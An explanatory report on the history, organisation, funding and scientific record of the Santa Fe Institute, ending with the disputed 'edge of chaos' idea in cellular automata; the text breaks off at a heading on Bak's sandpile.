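# The Santa Fe Institute and the record of interdisciplinary research institutes

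## What did the founders of the Santa Fe Institute set out to do?

The Santa Fe Institute is a small private research institute in the hills outside Santa Fe, New Mexico. Senior scientists founded it in 1984 as a home for interdisciplinary research, which combines the methods or knowledge of two or more disciplines. Most of them came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nearby government laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The institute has no departments or tenure, and most of the people who work there stay for between a day and a few years. Its subject is complexity science, which mostly uses mathematics and computer simulation to study systems whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts alone. Economies, immune systems and ant colonies are the usual examples. Other centres studied such systems before 1984. But according to the sociologist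 of science Fabrizio Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, the institute made a general science of complexity its mission, and institutes on several continents have since copied its methods and modest scale.

### Cowan's complaint about specialisation

The idea came from George Cowan, a chemist who had studied at Princeton under the physicist Eugene Wigner and then worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project's managers sent him from site to site as a troubleshooter, and according to the Santa Fe Institute's obituary, he was one of the very few people who knew all the separate components of the weapon. He went to Los Alamos in 1949 and stayed there, also founding the town's bank.

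John German's *Conception to birth*, the institute's own history of its early years, begins in the summer of 1956 at the Aspen Institute in Colorado, where scholars and artists met for open-ended discussion. Cowan, the only scientist in a session on literature, talked about entropy, the tendency of systems to move towards disorder, and what it might imply for human society. The talk went badly, but he liked the mixture of people and thought it would be even better if facts drove the discussion instead of essays. Cowan gave this account decades later, so hindsight may have made the link between Aspen and the Santa Fe Institute seem more direct than it was.

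The more immediate push came in the early 1980s, when Cowan sat on the White House Science Council, a panel of leading scientists that advised President Reagan's staff. The issues of the day included AIDS, energy supply and economic instability. Cowan found that the staff cared more about politics than about scientific factors, and he asked a fellow member, David Packard of Hewlett-Packard, what advice would be useful to them. Packard told him to study their agenda. Cowan took this as a reason for physical scientists to get involved in messy human affairs. The council's other weakness was that its members were distinguished specialists who often struggled with broad questions. *Review of the Santa Fe Institute* (Dillon, 2001), a working paper for a Harvard project on interdisciplinary work, reports this from M. Mitchell Waldrop's 1992 book *Complexity*.

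Cowan blamed specialization on the way science rewards people. Reductionism, the practice of isolating parts of a system and simplifying a problem until it can be solved, had served him well in his work on the bomb, and he did not object to it in itself. But he thought it was the surest way to win a Nobel Prize, which gave every ambitious young scientist a reason to specialize. Physics kept splitting into subfields whose members went to different conferences. He and his colleagues feared that discovery would slow as specialists repeated the same work, and that large social problems would go unsolved for lack of people with broad enough knowledge to work on them.

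In *Complexity II*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1992), a Nobel laureate who attended the founding meetings, gave a more specific argument. Most new fields, he wrote, start outside the departments that universities and funding agencies recognise. Radioastronomy, molecular biology and solid-state physics grew up in flexible places such as the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, the Rockefeller Institute and Bell Laboratories. An institute that deliberately worked in the gaps between fields could therefore expect to catch new ones early. The history is suggestive, but Anderson lists only successes and does not count the flexible places that produced no new fields. The places he names also had laboratories and large, steady budgets, which the Santa Fe group never got.

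Accounts differ on how discontented the founders were. Dillon writes that they were disenchanted. David Pines, a physicist from the University of Illinois who joined the group in 1983, told German that they had not been disillusioned at all, but thought universities were badly equipped to nurture new fields and wanted to help.

### The quarrel over a subject

In 1982 Cowan began holding weekly talks with senior colleagues at Los Alamos about big problems in science. The regulars included Nicholas Metropolis, who had supervised the construction of the laboratory's first computer, and the physicists Herbert Anderson, Stirling Colgate, Darragh Nagle, Peter Carruthers and Richard Slansky. Outsiders joined in 1983, including Pines and the particle physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had won a Nobel Prize and seemed to be very well connected. The group soon agreed on a rough plan for an institute that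 would grant PhDs and have no departments, with famous scholars as its faculty and a leading role for young postdoctoral researchers.

The founders could not agree on what people there would study. Metropolis proposed computer science, and some of the fellows backed him. Gell-Mann thought this and every other suggestion too narrow and too well established to excite anyone. He wanted what he called a grand synthesis, a framework that brings many separate facts under one explanation, as plate tectonics did for earthquakes, mountain ranges and the fit of the continents. His other examples included biological evolution and the theory of how stars make the chemical elements. In *The Concept of the Institute*, his opening address to the founding workshops, he argued that more syntheses could be expected because subfields were converging even as research grew more specialised. Particle physics,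 for instance, had practically merged with the study of the early universe. He said that such mergers join part of one discipline to part of another to form a new subject, and do not combine whole disciplines.

Gell-Mann persuaded the group to be ambitious, but they had not yet chosen a topic. The location suited that ambition. Asked why the founders had not settled near Harvard or Stanford, Gell-Mann (2009) said that anyone with a new idea in such places meets people who have already tried it and decided it was wrong.

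### The workshops of 1984

Herbert Anderson suggested that the founders invite the best people they could find and ask what interested them. Cowan later said they were picking people, not topics. Gell-Mann made many of the calls and expected polite refusals from busy scientists who barely knew his name, but he recalled in the interview *Early days at Santa Fe* that they asked whether they could come sooner. About nine in ten accepted. The MacArthur and Carnegie foundations gave $50,000, and the School of American Research in Santa Fe lent its boardroom. Some 60 guests came to two meetings, which Pines's *Original Foreword to the 1988 edition of Emerging Syntheses in Science* dates to 5–6 October and 10–11 November 1984. In one talk, Philip Anderson offered the mathematics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets, as a bridge between biology, physics and computer science.

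The liveliest account of the October meeting is by Stephen Wolfram, in *My Part in an Origin Story*, a physicist who later founded the software company behind Mathematica. At 25 he was by far the youngest person there, among a couple of dozen men mostly in their sixties. He had suspected that the project had more to do with the retirement plans of older physicists than with science. As the afternoon wore on, everyone wanted a share for his own field in what sounded like a great new university. Wolfram lost patience and asked what they would do if they raised only a few million dollars. Cowan asked him what he would suggest, and later that day Wolfram gave a talk proposing "complex systems theory" as the institute's subject. (On his website Wolfram remembers contrasting the few million with two billion. In the book version of the same memoir, Wolfram has hundreds of millions, which fits the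 founders' own plans much better.)

Wolfram's evidence came from cellular automata. In a basic cellular automaton, each cell in a row is black or white, and at every step it takes a new colour according to one fixed rule that depends only on its own colour and its neighbours'. Wolfram had found that some of these simple rules produce very complex patterns. This suggested that complicated behaviour does not need complicated causes, and that researchers could study how complexity arises without first choosing a particular system, such as an animal or a market.

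It is unclear how far this talk settled the matter. Wolfram reports that the invitation of July 1984 already referred to highly complex, interactive systems and that Gell-Mann was already talking about simplicity and complexity. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Research and study at Santa Fe. The founding workshops*, Gell-Mann did not mention Wolfram. He said that the theme emerged from the talks, and that he was surprised by how often they turned to complexity, learning and adaptation. Probably the word was already in use and Wolfram argued for treating complexity as a subject in its own right, and he claims little more than that.

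Dillon reports that the founders deliberately kept the word "complexity" vague so that it would cover a wide range of subjects. Cowan acknowledged in 1987 that no general quantitative measure of complexity existed, in a passage that the Santa Fe Institute (1994) reprinted in its tenth-anniversary Bulletin. The vagueness helped with recruiting, since a physicist, an economist and an archaeologist could all accept the invitation, but it weakened the science. Without a measure, nobody can say which systems a theory of complexity must cover, so it is hard to show that the theory is wrong. Li Vigni objects that, by the complexity scientists' own definition, almost anything that any discipline studies would qualify as complex.

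### Nonlinearity, emergence and cheap computers

Three ideas made the programme look possible to people who had spent their lives in physics. One was nonlinearity. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, and two causes acting together have the sum of their separate effects. A scientist can therefore cut a linear problem into pieces, solve each piece and add up the answers, but this method fails for a nonlinear system because the separate effects do not add up to the combined effect.

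A textbook model of an insect population shows how hard a nonlinear system can be to predict. Let *x* be this year's population as a share of the most its habitat could hold, and let next year's share be 4*x*(1 − *x*), so that the population grows when it is small and crashes when it nears the limit. After eight years, the model gives 0.448 if the share starts at 0.300, but 0.719 if it starts at 0.301. No ecologist can count insects that precisely, so the forecast fails within a decade, even though the rule is simple and involves no chance. Scientists call this extreme sensitivity to the starting value chaos. Many nonlinear systems are less sensitive, but Cowan believed that most questions in the social sciences were nonlinear, and that this was why their answers inspired so little confidence.

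Emergence is the appearance in a whole of behaviour that none of its parts has and that is hard to work out from the parts. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan and an early recruit, used New York's groceries to explain it to a Santa Fe audience in 1994. The city holds about a week's food at any time and nobody plans the supply, yet shoppers find what they want. Each shopper and firm follows rules of the form "if this happens, do that" and changes them with experience. Holland and his colleagues used the term "complex adaptive system" for a system of many interacting parts that change their behaviour with experience, such as an economy or an immune system.

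The founders hoped that what someone learned about one complex adaptive system would carry over to the rest. Holland's example was a draughts player whose early move sets up a triple jump much later. To improve, the player has to work out that the early move deserves some of the credit. Anything that learns by trial, whether a brain or a business firm, faces the same problem, so one solution might serve for all. Principles that held for every complex adaptive system would form the general theory of complexity, which was the nearest thing the founders had to Gell-Mann's synthesis. Holland acknowledged that in 1994 they were still guessing.

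The computer made all this seem practical. Nonlinear equations are hard to solve with pencil and paper, and physicists had long avoided them. A computer can instead start from chosen values and apply the equations over and over, while the scientist watches what happens. Cowan told Waldrop that by the early 1980s such numerical experiments had become almost commonplace among physical scientists. The Los Alamos scientists had a head start, because Metropolis had helped to invent the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer runs a calculation many times with random numbers and the scientist studies the spread of results. Small computers were also becoming cheap enough to put on a desk, and in 1988 the institute gave every fellow of its faculty a Macintosh.

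Institute scientists have since often said that complex systems require computers. Li Vigni calls this an after-the-fact justification, because other disciplines had studied cities and ecosystems for generations without simulation and the founders had intended to build laboratories.

### The campus and the convent

The documents Li Vigni found in the institute's archive are clear on that last point. The founding bylaws provided for laboratories. Gell-Mann contrasted the plan with the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which did no experiments and gave no degrees. The founders hoped for $230 million, of which $80 million would endow forty chairs, $60 million would employ a hundred scientists and $20 million would pay for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms. German cites a 1984 vision statement with a figure of $250 million, and Gell-Mann liked to speak of "3 units", each worth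 $100 million.

The institute's budget for 1985 was $83,000, about a three-thousandth of the endowment in the vision statement. "Most of us weren't any good at fundraising," Pines said. For a while the institute amounted to a post office box and a telephone in the Slanskys' bedroom. The founders had incorporated in May 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute because a treatment centre for alcoholics was already called the Santa Fe Institute. Cowan later bought the name for $5,000. In August 1986 he rented an office above a bank, and in mid-1987 the institute moved into a former convent, which it rented very cheaply from the diocese. Speakers lectured in the chapel, and Cowan worked in the Mother Superior's office.

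The institute was housed in a convent, which had room for desks, blackboards and conversation, and it became a place for work that needed only those. Gell-Mann maintained in 1997 that the founders had always meant to begin with theory and computing. This is compatible with the archive, since he had said in 1984 that theory would come first and experiments would follow. Lack of money made the first stage permanent. According to Pines, the founders did not formally give up the larger plan for a university until after Cowan left the presidency in 1991. Nobody can say how that university would have done, and the institute's later results are evidence only about the smaller version.

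### What would have counted as success

Gell-Mann's address and Holland's lecture suggest one possible measure of the institute's success, a general theory of complexity on the scale of plate tectonics. In *Plans for the Future*, his closing remarks to the workshops, Cowan offered another when he said that the emerging syntheses might in time be recognized as new disciplines. His years on the Science Council suggest a more practical measure, solved problems in existing fields from economics to medicine. Holland tied the practical aim to the theoretical one, telling his audience that without a theory nobody would solve AIDS or understand trade balances. He may have been wrong, since an institute could well settle a question in immunology or economics without coming near a general theory.

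The founders also wanted to apply the methods of the physical sciences to the social sciences. Cowan thought in 1984 that this might prove the most important achievement of the twenty-first century. Li Vigni interprets the aim as a plan of conquest, with no intention of a two-way exchange. The early board was lopsided, and at its first meeting, in March 1985, trustees complained that it had too many physical scientists and too many people from Los Alamos. But "conquest" seems a strong word, because trustees objected to the imbalance so early and, from 1987, the institute had economists who could argue back.

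By the tenth anniversary, Cowan was judging the institute by a gentler standard. He said its main success was a community in which physical scientists talk to social scientists, and that people liked to come back. That standard doesn't measure research results, and comparing the institute's record with others' requires a stricter one. This report therefore calls a result *durable* if, at least ten years after publication, it is either a finding that has stood up to independent tests or a method that others still use. Ten years gives excitement time to fade and other researchers time to try the work for themselves. Press coverage and well-attended workshops do not count. A simulation technique counts if people elsewhere still run it, even if the theory behind it has been abandoned. The definition will miss some real influence that nobody can check, such as a conversation in the convent courtyard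 that changed what a visitor worked on for the next twenty years. It is also a lower bar than the one Gell-Mann set, since many modest papers meet it, as plate tectonics does.

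## How does the institute work without departments or tenure, and who pays for it?

Most university scientists belong to a department, which teaches a subject and hires people to cover it. They hope for tenure, a permanent post that an employer can seldom take away. The Santa Fe Institute has no departments or tenure. It employs a few researchers for limited terms and relies on part-time work from a far larger group whose salaries other institutions pay. The founders had planned a university, but the institute has kept this arrangement for more than thirty years since abandoning that plan.

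### Residents, borrowed professors and visitors

The Santa Fe Institute's call for fellows starting in 2027, *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship*, describes a small resident group of ten resident faculty and 21 postdoctoral fellows. Resident faculty have their main post at the institute and hold appointments of several years. Dillon found in 2001 that most residents stayed for a few years at most, but people can stay much longer without tenure. For example, SFI Press, the institute's publishing arm, lists the physicist Geoffrey West, who became president in 2005, among the resident faculty.

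Postdoctoral fellows, who finished their PhDs within about the last six years, come for up to three years, choose their own research and get some money for collaborations. Candidates may come from any science but need strong mathematical and computing skills. The institute invites them to say which parts of their work would be hard to pursue in an ordinary university and what workshop they would like to run. Fellows make up two-thirds of the scientists in residence, so most resident scientists at any time will leave within three years.

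The external faculty are more than a hundred researchers who work elsewhere and return for repeated visits. The Santa Fe Institute (2013) reported that in 2012 they came from 75 institutions in 16 countries. Li Vigni notes that such associates typically spend only a few weeks a year at a complexity institute. This keeps costs down, since universities pay the professors' salaries all year and Santa Fe gets some of their best ideas. But the institute therefore depends on the university system it was set up to escape, because professors can spend a month on a strange project in New Mexico when they have tenured jobs to return to.

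Shorter-stay visitors, about a thousand a year, do much of the rest of the work. They often come for a working group, a small meeting on one question. These groups form and dissolve as people's interests change. The Santa Fe Institute's *In search of the optimal toolkit* describes a four-day meeting in August 2025 where molecular biologists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers looked for hidden rules that govern proteins. After a meeting, participants go home and continue by email, and administrators hope they will also spread the institute's methods among their colleagues. Some visitors have no obvious connection with the science, such as the novelist Cormac McCarthy, who was on a long stay when Dillon visited in 2001.

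The institute recruits people earlier in their careers through its summer school, which it has run for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers since 1988. By 2001 the course lasted four weeks and covered complex behaviour in mathematical, physical and biological systems. More than a thousand students attended between 1988 and 2010. Li Vigni met former students when he visited complexity institutes in Europe and the United States, and he credits the schools with establishing the field's standard tools.

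The building and the office rules serve the same purpose as the visits. Bunk's *The Institute Different* describes a 1950s hacienda in three descending "pods", the second of which is a shared area full of comfortable furniture. Most offices open onto large common rooms, and nearly every door was open when Dillon visited. Officemates must work on different problems, or at least be at different career stages. One administrator told Dillon that she and her officemate had become much more involved in each other's work by overhearing each other's conversations.

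### Mark Newman's route through the institute

Mark Newman's career shows how the institute's appointments work. He took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Oxford in 1991 and moved to Cornell, first as a postdoctoral researcher and then as a research associate. In 1994 he went to a conference in Santa Fe because he liked the work on evolution by Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist at the institute. He was a postdoctoral fellow there from 1996 to 1998 and then a research professor. When Dillon met him, he had been there for five years and was sorry that his time was nearly up.

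During those years Newman worked on extinctions in the fossil record and on networks of scientists who write papers together. Asked why he had strayed from physics, he said that he would rather think about "where the dinosaurs lay eggs" than about a lump of metal. He read deeply in one narrow part of another field and used that knowledge to attract a collaborator from it. His collaborator on social networks was a sociologist, who knew which questions others had already answered and which led nowhere, while Newman supplied mathematics that sociologists rarely used.

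The institute clearly helped Newman. It gave him a fellowship after a visit, did not require him to teach physics or publish in physics journals, and put him near colleagues with similar habits. One was Ricard Solé, a physicist from Barcelona on the external faculty, who wrote with Newman about extinction. But Newman was already an accomplished physicist when he arrived, and he might have come to study networks even if he had stayed at Cornell.

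James Crutchfield's case is stronger evidence that the lack of departments mattered. He was a physicist at Berkeley who used theory, electronic circuits and simulations to study how systems learn patterns. Senior colleagues told him several times to choose between theory and experiment. He complained that he saw the Berkeley colleagues he needed to talk to only when they all flew to a conference on another coast. After visiting the institute in the late 1980s, he joined its external faculty, divided his time for several years, and then moved to Santa Fe full-time.

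### How large it is

The number of people at a visiting institute depends on whom one counts. Dillon counted about 15 full-time scientists in 2001. Crutchfield told him in the same season that the resident research population was 50 and would probably reach 70 or 80 by summer, so Crutchfield must have been including long-stay visitors and students. The institute's finances are also hard to track. NonprofitScan's *Santa Fe Institute* compiles revenue from the institute's tax returns, and ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* gives spending for 2024, but revenue can be far above or below spending in any one year.

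| Year | Scientists in residence | External faculty | Visitors a year | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | – | – | – | Budget over $1 million | Li Vigni |
| 2001 | About 15 | – | Over 100 | Budget about $12 million | Dillon; Li Vigni |
| 2012 | – | Over 100 | – | Revenue $16.8 million | Santa Fe Institute; NonprofitScan |
| 2014 | – | – | – | Revenue $13.3 million | NonprofitScan |
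| 2026 | 31 | Over 100 | About 1,000 | Spending $17.0 million (in 2024) | Santa Fe Institute; ProPublica |

The number of scientists in residence has roughly doubled since 2001. The tenfold rise in visitors may partly reflect a change in counting, for instance if the recent figure includes everyone who attends a workshop. American prices rose by about three-quarters between 2001 and 2024, so the $17.0 million of 2024 bought somewhat less than $12 million did in 2001. The institute stopped growing in real terms after its first fifteen years or so, though it continued to bring in more people.

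### What Dillon found in 2001

Dillon and a colleague, Kaley Middlebrooks, spent five days at the institute and interviewed seven researchers and five administrators for about an hour and a half each. They belonged to a Harvard team that had chosen the institute as an example of outstanding interdisciplinary work, and everyone they interviewed was still part of the institute. The study is good evidence of how the institute ran, but weak evidence that its arrangement produces better science than a department would, because Dillon did not compare the institute's output with anyone else's.

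Dillon attributed much of the success to selection. Administrators looked for researchers with a reputation for rigour, an interest in interdisciplinary work, a knack for choosing good questions and some ability to teach. Those who preferred to work alone were generally not invited, or not invited back, which may be why Dillon heard so few complaints. He also thought a common language helped, since nearly everyone seemed to use nonlinear dynamics or similar mathematics, but he admitted he did not know enough about the range of projects to be sure.

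The common language was that of physics, which caused trouble with biologists. Crutchfield would begin a promising conversation with an experimenter, then lose them when he started writing equations on the board. He learned to look for biologists who already liked theory and not to spend time trying to convert the others. This saved him effort but cut him off from the people most likely to tell him that a model left out something important. Solé said that physics had been very useful to him in biology, but that biology had hardly changed how he did physics.

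Growth caused a different problem. Crutchfield had known everyone in the building until about eighteen months before the interview, and it worried him that he no longer did. Some people missed the crowded convent. Several people, mostly administrators, complained about internal communication. They enjoyed the lack of hierarchy, but decisions sometimes waited because nobody knew who should make them, and colleagues got left out of important conversations by accident.

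The lack of hierarchy was recent. Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist from the University of New Mexico who became president in the mid-1990s, told Dillon she was surprised to find that a few people at the top ran an institute famous for showing how order can arise without a leader. Scientists had no part in the institute's decisions, the people in charge were remote from the research, and senior members wrote all the grant applications. Goldberg had researchers write their own applications and gave her administrators wide freedom in their own areas. Dillon's account of the change comes from Goldberg and her staff, and the administrators he interviewed thought the change had worked.

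Researchers still disagreed about two parts of the design. Some wanted more residents and some tenured posts, because long collaborations need people who stay. Others thought that steady turnover made the institute productive and that permanent staff would make it rigid. The institute still does not offer tenure. A senior member even suggested that it might have to give up complexity itself to stay fresh. The other disagreement was over experiments. Goldberg, who had spent most of her career in a laboratory, wanted some experimental work to balance the theory. Several colleagues disagreed, and by then the building had no room for it.

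### Why there are no laboratories

Li Vigni went through the institute's archive to find out why its scientists, who study cells, cities and markets, have no equipment except computers. The first reason was money. Daniel Stein, a physicist who was there in the early years, told Li Vigni that an experimental programme would have cost much more than the founders could raise. Kauffman remembered visiting a beautiful site west of the town where a larger institute, perhaps with laboratories, could have been built.

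The shortage of money also decided where the institute ended up. In the early 1990s Cowan gave funds towards a mansion in the hills, known as the Hurley Residence, in a neighbourhood of well-off, often retired people. Some of them objected because they feared traffic, new buildings on open land and a sale to a worse neighbour if the institute went broke. A few suspected a government think tank. The managers promised to hold summer schools elsewhere, gave up laboratories and pointed out that a developer might otherwise build 22 houses. Bruce Abell, the vice president, told the city's Board of Adjustment in 1993 that "the only experiments are conducted on whiteboards and computers". The city approved the purchase, with a ban on laboratories and student dormitories, and the institute moved in the following year.

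The ban is the newest part of Li Vigni's account, but it probably mattered less than he suggests in calling it the ultimate obstacle. The institute had already gone nine years without a laboratory when the ban came, and it could still have rented lab space elsewhere in town if it had the money. The restriction Li Vigni quotes covers chemical and biological work and hazardous materials. It does not obviously rule out a room where volunteers play economic games on computers, which would have been cheap and useful to an institute with an economics programme.

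The scientists' background explains that gap better. The first active fellows were computer scientists, computational biologists and computational economists. Among the researchers and students of 2001, Li Vigni counted eleven from physics, eight from computer science or mathematics, four from the life sciences and three from economics and related subjects. People with this training saw themselves as modellers and left experiments to colleagues elsewhere, so their equipment was cheap. The institute replaced its computer cluster for $50,000 in 2013, and technology took about 2% of the budget in 2019 and 2020.

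After a 1995 article in *Scientific American* accused the institute of losing touch with facts, its leaders tried to make up for its lack of laboratories. In its 1996 call for postdoctoral fellows, the institute promised special consideration to applicants who planned experiments or data collection at other institutions. Later directors of complexity institutes copied the cheap model without laboratories, and Li Vigni thinks its low cost is a large part of why it spread.

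### Who pays

The institute is funded mainly by private money. In 2012, private sources, including over 300 donors, provided more than 65% of its funding, and most of the rest presumably came from federal science agencies such as the National Science Foundation. Recent tax returns do not show the private share as clearly. Contributions made up 91% of revenue in 2024, according to ProPublica, but American charities report government grants under the same heading as gifts.

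The institute's income is very uneven. Annual revenue ranged from $9.5 million to $22.2 million between 2011 and 2020, then jumped to $57.8 million in 2021, fell to $11.4 million in 2022 and $9.2 million in 2023, and rose to $51.8 million in 2024. A few very large gifts probably explain the two high years, since charities usually record a promise of several years' money in the year the donor makes it. The institute ran at a loss in between. In 2022 it spent $15.4 million, about $4 million more than it took in, according to Intellispect, another compiler of tax returns.

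After the financial crisis, many of the institute's best donors became more careful, and in August 2010 the management cut spending drastically and reduced salaries, as the president, Jerry Sabloff, explained in *State of the Institute 2011*. The recent gifts give the institute some protection against similar cuts. Net assets stood at $84.4 million at the end of 2024, about five years' spending, though part of that must be buildings or money that donors have restricted to particular purposes. After inflation, that is a small fraction of the endowment the founders had hoped for.

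Foundations that file public returns account for a small part of this. Grantable's *Santa Fe Institute* lists $8.9 million from 42 foundations between 2019 and 2025, led by the McKinnon Family Foundation with $2.8 million and the James S. McDonnell Foundation with $1.2 million. The list omits a $6.5 million grant from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, which would have come first. Individual donors are very important. Ian McKinnon, an investor, became chairman of the trustees in April 2025, and William H. Miller, another trustee and former chairman, runs the investment firm Miller Value Partners. Relying on rich individuals also carries a reputational risk. In 2010 the institute accepted $25,000 from a foundation of the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and in 2019 it gave the same sum to a local group that supports victims of sexual abuse.

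Companies help pay for the institute through its business network, now called the Applied Complexity Network, which also includes some government agencies. Members may send people to the institute's meetings or to work there for a time. In the 1990s executives came to hear what they could learn about running a firm from ant colonies and ecosystems. In 1997 Kauffman and the accounting firm Ernst & Young started BiosGroup, a company that sold software and advice based on complexity science, for instance on managing supply chains. Its clients included Boeing, Southwest Airlines and Procter & Gamble. In 2000 Procter & Gamble invested $5 million in BiosGroup and Ford invested $8 million, together about as much as the institute's annual budget. BiosGroup employed some 150 people at its peak, several times the institute's own staff, but by 2003 another company had bought its consulting business.

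### Did the donors shape the ideas?

The historian Erik Baker (2022), in *The ultimate think tank*, argues that this money changed the institute. He writes that it increasingly depended on corporations and libertarian business leaders in the 1990s and 2000s. He thinks the donors valued the people they met in Santa Fe as much as the ideas. In an interview with History of the Human Sciences, *Erik Baker on entrepreneurs, libertarians, 'philanthrocapitalists' and the Santa Fe Institute*, he says the founders assumed that money would follow famous names. When it didn't, they courted a few large funders, and the institute's interests narrowed from bringing brilliant people together to the study of complex adaptive systems.

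That subject appealed to libertarians because it resembled the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets produce a "spontaneous order" that nobody designs. If an economy is a complex adaptive system like an ecosystem, planners look unnecessary. According to Baker, donors encouraged the scientists to develop this comparison, and the institute used the idea of the complex adaptive system to justify the outsourcing, downsizing and removal of middle management then under way in the American economy. In a 2022 article on Hayek and the institute, Li Vigni similarly argued that the notion of a complex adaptive system makes a capitalist economy look natural, and that the institute was itself designed like a nimble firm in a competitive market.

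The institute's ideas do resemble Hayek's, and people there acknowledge it. The economist Robert Axtell, in *Hayek Enriched by Complexity Enriched by Hayek*, which lists the institute among his affiliations, calls parts of Hayek's work prominent precursors of the field. But the resemblance doesn't show that anyone paid for either body of thought. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *Hayek, F. A. von (1899--1992)* (2014), repeats a joke that Hayek the profound social scientist has an evil twin, Hayek the right-wing ideologue, and finds both in every book. A modeller can borrow the social science and ignore the ideology. Shalizi also says that Li Vigni's article misreads an old piece of his, though he adds that he has yet to give the article a fair reading.

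The dates weaken both critics' arguments. Complexity was already a theme of the founding workshops, before the institute had any corporate money, so donors can at most have strengthened an existing interest. The comparison with a nimble firm is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's account that scientists had no say in running the institute when she arrived in the mid-1990s, the same period in which executives were coming to learn about leaderless organisation.

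Samuel Bowles is the hardest person to fit to the claim about libertarians. He began as a Marxist economist, and Baker says that Harvard denied him tenure for his politics. He came to the institute at the end of the 1990s and turned its economics programme towards human cooperation and fairness. In 2017 he and two colleagues published an essay on Hayek, which the institute announced under the headline *Hayek’s market algorithm is not the road to laissez faire*. Baker replies that Bowles kept his belief in equality but came to expect progress from enterprising individuals and private organisations more than from the state. That may be a fair reading of Bowles, but it widens the claim so much that almost any privately funded institute concerned with poverty would count as evidence for it.

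The Omidyar Network's grant is a better test of influence, because the donor chose the theme. In early 2022 several philanthropic agencies announced more than $40 million for five centres that would rethink how markets and governments relate to people, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Emerging Political Economies Leadership Summit*. Santa Fe's share paid for a five-year programme on inequality in the modern economy. The institute's president, David Krakauer, introduced the programme by saying that Adam Smith had meant free markets to remedy social ills and had not foreseen everything that followed. So a large donor could still set the institute's agenda in 2022, and this one steered it towards criticism of the free market.

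## What became of the search for a general theory of complexity?

The general theory of complexity rested on John Holland's claim that the same principles govern all complex adaptive systems. In a lecture quoted in John Horgan's *Scientific American* article *From Complexity to Perplexity* (1995), Holland called this an "intuition". Horgan noted that Holland was known as one of the field's more modest members.

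An intuition like this cannot be tested until someone states the principles. During the institute's first decade, people connected with it had two proposals precise enough to test. The edge of chaos is the idea that systems process information best at the border between rigid order and randomness. Self-organised criticality is the idea that many systems drive themselves into a state where one small push can set off a collapse of any size. Stuart Kauffman linked his theory of the origin of life to both.

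### The edge of chaos

Christopher Langton, a champion of artificial life (the simulation of living things on computers), and Norman Packard, who coined the phrase, developed the idea with cellular automata, the rows of black and white cells that Wolfram had talked about in 1984. An automaton's rule is a lookup table. If each cell sees only itself and one neighbour on each side, and 0 stands for white and 1 for black, the table has eight entries. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, give this example:

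| Cell and its two neighbours | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under this rule the middle cell takes the majority colour of the three cells. Langton described a rule by a single number, lambda (λ), which for two colours is the share of 1s in the bottom row. For this rule, lambda is four out of eight, or 0.5. A rule with λ = 0 turns every cell white at the first step.

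Langton tested large random samples of rules at each value of λ. At low values the cells typically soon froze. As λ rose, they fell into short repeating cycles, then made long-lived irregular patterns, and finally looked random. He compared the change to a solid melting. With two colours, swapping black and white changes nothing essential, so the sequence reverses above 0.5 and there are two border regions. Packard put them at roughly 0.25 and 0.80. Langton reasoned that computation requires both storing and moving information. Information doesn't move for long in a frozen row and doesn't seem to be preserved in a random one, so he expected to find the rules that can compute near the border.

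Packard tested this in 1988 with a task on a ring of cells. The automaton has to turn every cell black if more than half of them started black, and white otherwise. This is hard because each cell responds only to nearby cells. The majority rule in the table fails even on seven cells. It turns 0110100 into 0111000 in one step and then never changes it, leaving three black cells when all seven should be white.

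In Packard's rules, each cell responds to itself and three neighbours on each side, so each rule is a table of 128 entries and there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. He searched them with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. It began with random rules spread evenly between λ = 0 and λ = 1 and scored each by the share of cells that ended up the right colour, over many starting rows. It then replaced the worst rules with offspring that combined parts of two survivors, with a few random changes. After 100 generations the rules had gathered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to the two borders. Packard concluded that when survival depends on complex computation, evolution tends to select systems near the edge of chaos.

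Melanie Mitchell, a former student of Holland's, tried to reproduce the result at the institute with Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield. Their 1993 paper, *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, reports 30 runs, each with 100 rules, a ring of 149 cells and 300 starting rows per generation. They could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so they chose reasonable values for the rest and checked that small changes to them did not matter. Their rules gathered at about 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up near either border.

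Their argument for why this should happen is more persuasive than the experiment. The task treats black and white alike. A rule with λ below 0.5 produces white more often than black, so on some rows with a black majority it will reduce the number of black cells and may tip the row towards the wrong answer. A rule with λ above 0.5 has the same problem on some rows with a white majority. Good rules should therefore lie close to 0.5. A rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed for another purpose has a λ of exactly 0.5 and scored about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the best evolved rule. It behaves in an orderly way, although Packard's own measurements put λ = 0.5 in the middle of the chaotic region. When the team let rules survive at random, the population still drifted to 0.5, because far more rules have a λ near 0.5 than near any other value.

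Neither Packard's experiment nor the re-run could show whether computation in general favours the edge of chaos, because symmetry determines where the best rules for this task lie. Mitchell and colleagues said so, and they never discovered why Packard's rules had ended up elsewhere. The deeper problem was that λ predicts only average behaviour. In the middle of its range, two rules with the same λ can behave quite differently.

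The idea did better with a different system. Crutchfield and Karl Young had studied the insect population formula given at the beginning of this report, replacing the 4 with an adjustable growth rate. They found that at the growth rate where chaos begins, the patterns it produces abruptly become richer, in a sense that computer scientists can define exactly. So the edge of chaos describes something real in at least one equation. As of 1993, nobody had shown that it held for cellular automata, let alone for living things. Mitchell complained to Horgan that the idea's defenders answered criticism by changing the definition.

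### Bak's sandpile

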